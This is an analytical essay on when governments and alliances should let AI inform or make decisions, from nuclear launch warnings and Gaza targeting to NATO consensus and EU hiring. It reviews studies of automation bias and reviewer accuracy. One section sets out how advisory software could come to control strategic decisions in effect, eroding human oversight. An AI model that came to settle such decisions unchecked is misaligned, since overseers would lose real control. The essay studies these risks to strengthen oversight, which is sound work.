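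Organisations can also be too quick to call an act reversible. An agency can later issue a travel permit it wrongly refused, but the applicant may already have missed a funeral.

Governments can sometimes take a reversible step before an irreversible one. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs compiled by Erskine, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting what governments do with AI-assisted warnings of a nuclear attack, giving priority to tasks such as calculating evasive manoeuvres. Unlike a missile, a submarine that moves because of a false alarm can return. But the other side might see the movement and think an attack was coming, so governments would have to choose such steps carefully.

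### Can anyone check the output?

Where results come in regularly, an organisation can compare software with people and use whichever makes fewer mistakes. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who also contributed to the collection, thinks software should replace people only if it is more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

A system's good record in ordinary cases may be a poor guide to how it will handle the rare case that matters most. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply this to software that detects nuclear missile launches. Tests measure its average accuracy but cannot predict what it will do with one particular image. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have also found that it makes mistakes a person would easily avoid.

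Suppose a warning program assesses its sensor data once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million assessments. It makes 525,600 assessments a year, so it would give a false alarm about every two years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, engineers would need *n* independent tests without a single false alarm, where:

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{n} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

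Neither software nor officers have a record of judging real nuclear attacks, so nobody knows how often either would be wrong. Many people conclude that a person must decide, but the missing record is a reason to distrust any single judgement, including an officer's, and to wait for a second, independent source. An officer can add knowledge from outside the sensors, for example that relations are calm and that an attack with two missiles would make no sense. A language model could now consider such things too, but its performance would be just as hard to measure.

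### How much time is there?

When a decision has to be made within seconds, people can only set the rules beforehand, but speed is no reason to leave them out of a decision that can take several days. Software complicates this distinction because it changes how much time people have.

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI will give leaders more time in a nuclear crisis, as some governments hope it will. A nuclear missile usually arrives within 30 minutes, and someone has to check the software's warning because a false alarm could start a war. Suppose analysts need six minutes to assess a launch and software needs one. If checking the software's answer takes three minutes, the president gains two minutes. But if the check takes eight minutes because nobody can see how the software reached its answer, the president loses three. The objection is weaker if analysts would have made the same checks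 anyway, since the software then lets them start sooner.

Commanders can also be the reason staff have little time to check a machine's suggestions. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of Israel's use of AI to suggest bombing targets in Gaza, which +972 Magazine and Local Call reported. Anonymous sources told the two outlets that the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much certainty commanders required. On either account, commanders decided how carefully staff would check the targets.

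Lack of time is thus a good argument for automation when an incoming missile sets the deadline, but a poor one when software produces proposals faster than staff can read them, because the organisation could slow the software down or hire more staff. Armed forces may reply that the enemy sets the pace in war, but this is true only for some targets, such as a launcher about to fire.

### Is it a question of fact or of value?

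Many people would let software establish facts but leave questions of value to humans. For example, a program can estimate how many civilians live near a bridge, but whether destroying the bridge is worth the risk to them is a moral and political question, and whoever answers it should have to defend the answer.

In practice, values also affect the factual estimates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes two programs built for an experiment at the EU's Joint Research Centre to predict how well job applicants would do at a task. The program that used gender and nationality was 91% accurate, and the one that ignored them was just under 85% accurate. No test can settle how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, but someone has to decide before the software can predict anything.

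Officials could make that choice openly and let the software apply it. This keeps the value judgement human if officials know they are making one and if new cases resemble those they had in mind.

Questions of value also make it hard to tell whether a reviewer is doing a good job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses recruiters who oversee hiring software. The software's maker may have used a statistical measure of fairness, but the recruiter has to follow EU discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition. There may be no accepted right answer, so it can be hard to tell whether a recruiter who agrees with the software thought about the case or just deferred to it.

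AI may also be useful for questions of value. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue in Erskine's collection that it could help leaders in a nuclear crisis to see that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. This is a good reason to ask a model for advice but a much weaker reason to let it choose, because governments disagree about values. A government that loses a vote has some reason to accept the result because it took part, but it has no similar reason to accept a model's preferences.

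### Does anyone deserve a reason from a person?

In an article on the EU's AI Act, Corrêa distinguishes two purposes of human oversight: reducing bias and error, and making a particular person accountable. Better software weakens only the first reason for oversight. Even if a program made fewer mistakes than officers when refusing travellers, a refused traveller might still want an answer from someone who could have decided differently.

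Many decisions don't need a human explanation. Travellers, for example, rarely ask why their applications succeeded. A human explanation can also be less useful than an automatic one. An officer who copies a standard phrase into a refusal gives the applicant less information than a program that lists the facts behind the refusal and identifies which ones the applicant could correct.

The applicant therefore needs someone with the time and authority to change the decision, not just a human signature. Software could correct simple errors, such as a wrong date of birth. A person is most useful when the applicant objects to the rule itself or has a case that the rule-makers never considered.

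When a state goes to war, it owes its citizens and other countries an explanation. Erskine and Miller point to Britain's inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. A government that had relied on a model it could not explain would have much less to tell such an inquiry.

### The case for delegating more

People also make terrible mistakes, though these criteria mostly treat a human decision as the safe choice. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. The Patriot crew in Kuwait made the opposite error by trusting a computer that was wrong.

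The philosopher Karina Vold, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, argues that software could reduce the effects of fatigue and emotion on commanders, and narrow down and rank their options. Software can also save labour. Kahn and colleagues cite an American army corps that used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The freed staff could spend longer on difficult cases, though a commander might prefer to have them find more targets.

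National bias gives international organisations a further reason to delegate decisions to machines. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, German and Italian recruiters and bankers tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Officials whom governments lend to an international body may also favour their own country, especially if their next job depends on its government. Software could apply the same standard to every country.

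Software can have national biases too. In an article for the Modern War Institute, James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, describes a computer program the Soviet Union built to warn of an American surprise attack. The Soviets often fed it biased data, which made their leaders more afraid. Even so, software is easier to test for bias than an official, because staff can swap the names of two countries and run the case again.

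Delegation could also reduce the delays that consensus causes. NATO's members might agree in a calm period that extra patrols will begin automatically if someone jams satellite navigation over a certain area for five days. No government could then hold up the patrols to win a concession on something else, and Russia could not stop them by pressuring one member. Such rules would suit modest measures that are easy to end, but they would suit sanctions or the use of force much less well, because a government may have good reason to object if circumstances have changed. The allies would still have to agree on the rule, so some of the delay would only come earlier.

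### The case for reserving some decisions

People who want to reserve certain decisions for humans can accept all this evidence of human error and still argue that some decisions are valid only if the right people make them. Even a very accurate opinion poll could not replace an election, because voters have a right to choose as well as an interest in a good result.

The same applies to the consent of member states. Suppose a model could predict each NATO government's position with 99% accuracy. If its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 32 right would be:

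$$0.99^{32} \approx 72\%$$

The model would misjudge at least one government in more than a quarter of decisions. Even a perfect model would not solve the problem, because governments bargain, change their minds and answer to parliaments. Each ally has also kept the right to say no, and acting on a prediction would take that right away.

Governments can agree in advance to let software act, as they do when they pre-delegate authority to commanders. Such consent is convincing only for situations they could reasonably foresee, and the software may change after they vote. The permission could therefore expire each year unless all the allies renew it, and end early if the software changes substantially. This would let a single government block renewal, but no government would be stuck with a system it no longer trusted.

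Legitimacy also depends on who controls the software. Erskine and Miller warn that if a government relies on outside companies' systems when it decides to go to war, the decision may seem partly beyond the government's control. An international organisation has the same problem with its suppliers, and it has another if some members understand the software much better than others.

The argument from moral responsibility is that someone should have to live with a decision to kill. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders who think of a model as a reasoning colleague will hand it their responsibility along with the work. They also say that such systems do not really deliberate. That claim has become harder to defend as the models have improved, but their concern about responsibility does not depend on it. A model cannot resign, lose an election or stand trial, so a leader who blames the model leaves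 nobody to face the consequences.

Requiring human decisions would cause avoidable civilian deaths if software would kill fewer civilians than officers would. For a task that armed forces repeat many times, such as telling a bus from a missile launcher, good evidence of fewer deaths should outweigh the wish for a human decision each time, provided that a commander answers for using the software. There could be no comparable evidence for decisions about whether to start a war, because they are too rare and too different from one another for anyone to calculate an error rate.

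### Four complications in the decision to go to war

Erskine led a project on such decisions at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine and Miller, who organised its workshops together, group the problems AI could cause into four "complications".

1. **Machines displace human judgement.** Deterrence assumes that the people on the other side feel fear, hold back and understand signals. Deeks imagines an autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot interpret a warning shot, so that a signal meant to prevent a fight fails to do so.
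2. **People defer to machines.** They may accept outputs without checking them and gradually lose their own expertise. Neil Renic, another contributor, thinks leaders could also lose the moral and political wisdom that they need to ask the right questions about war.
3. **Nobody can explain the result.** Sarah Logan notes that governments normally leave records of their discussions, which help to hold leaders to account after an unjust war. If AI replaces some of those discussions, the records may not exist.
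4. **Organisations change.** Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that a state that builds AI into its institutions may become worse at learning, and therefore less responsive to criticism from other countries.

The evidence for these complications is uneven. Researchers have tested automation bias in experiments, but the claim about institutional learning is mainly a prediction. The project also considered arguments for possible benefits, including Vold's about fatigue and Wheeler and Holmes's about fear.

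The complications concern states, but some could be worse in an alliance. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each develop their own AI systems and give the president conflicting assessments. NATO's members have many more between them. Conflicting assessments can be useful because they show leaders that the situation is uncertain. The greater danger is that staff merge them into a single compromise before any leader sees them.

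### How advice could turn into control

Johnson's main argument is that machines could come to control strategic decisions without anyone agreeing to it. Nuclear powers broadly accept for now that they should not delegate launch decisions in advance. But they may use AI for advice, and Johnson expects its influence to grow as follows:

1. People distrust the software at first, but trust it more as it proves reliable, even when there is evidence that a particular answer is wrong.
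2. If it does well in complex wargames, planners start to regard its judgement as equal or superior to an officer's.
3. Staff obey it as they would a person in authority, or treat it as a member of the team and make less effort themselves. Psychologists call this reduced effort "social loafing".
4. The recommendation in effect settles the matter, although the rule that a human decides has never changed.

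Johnson concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea". He also expects authoritarian governments to be more attracted to automation, because it would let a leader who fears a coup rely on fewer people. He acknowledges that there is no evidence that China has delegated launch authority in advance. His argument about authoritarian governments is less convincing, because a leader who fears disloyal generals might also fear disloyal programmers, and democracies have their own reasons to automate, such as speed and cost.

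The psychological argument is stronger, but it relies on research from other settings. It matters most if trained staff who review AI recommendations do stop checking them.

### Does it help if a human approves?

The usual compromise is that software recommends and a person approves. This gives the person responsibility, but it reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. If *a* is the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, review reduces errors when:

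$$(1 - a)\,c > a\,s$$

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the software's wrong answers and changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the software is 80% accurate, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 120 errors and adds 32. If it is 95% accurate, the same reviewer corrects 30 errors and adds 38, so the results are worse than without review. As software improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it. But research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people rely on wrong advice more often when the software is consistently very accurate.

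The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A reviewer who can only cancel strikes may let a target escape by cancelling one wrongly, but may also save a school. Review could therefore be worth having even if it increased the total number of mistakes.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

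People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after receiving its advice an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about it, and that they learn its limits as they come to know more.

The experiment measures willingness to follow AI better than it measures harm, because changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little reason to trust their own answers over an adviser's.

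Gaudeul and colleagues tested people on a task closer to their own jobs. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

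| Group | Professionals | Effect on choices between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women |
| AI that ignored gender and nationality | 474 | No clear preference |
| AI that used gender and nationality | 477 | Favoured men |

The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. This group followed its AI as readily as the other group followed the fair AI. The professionals using the discriminatory AI also became biased against Italian applicants.

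Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject useful advice from software, rather than automation bias. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the overall preference between men and women. Reviewers can therefore overrule software often and still pass on its bias. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

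Neither experiment could show what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, which is an important kind of mistake, because participants reacted to recommendations. The aircraft experiment may also underestimate automation bias, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first.

### Can training make reviewers better?

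Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results on AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
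| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They seem no better at accepting correct advice, but that figure is doubtful. The cadets' 516 trials are about the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. Some of the "rejections" may therefore be cases where a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

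Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier. General knowledge of AI had no clear effect in the adjusted results, so a course on how AI works may not be enough. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could make beginners rely on AI too much, although their study did not follow anyone through a course. A better test would be to assign officers to training at random, then give them wrong recommendations in their normal work several months later.

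The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. That was reasonable, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Training people to trust well-tested software helps only if the organisation tells them honestly how well it has tested the software.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Even well-trained reviewers may get worse at reviewing if software does most of the work. Erskine and Miller warn of this loss of skill but don't measure it. Horowitz and Kahn's results offer some indirect support. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. If staff become worse at a task, they may therefore rely on the software more and get less practice.

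New analysts usually learn on easy cases, which are also the first cases an organisation gives to software. Analysts who see only difficult cases may never learn what a normal one looks like.

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Seismologists don't need to calculate the position of every earthquake by hand, for example. But staff need to notice when the software is wrong and to keep working when it fails. An air defence centre could test this twice a year by having officers classify recorded aircraft tracks without the software. If they scored little better than chance, the allies would know that an officer's approval had become a formality.
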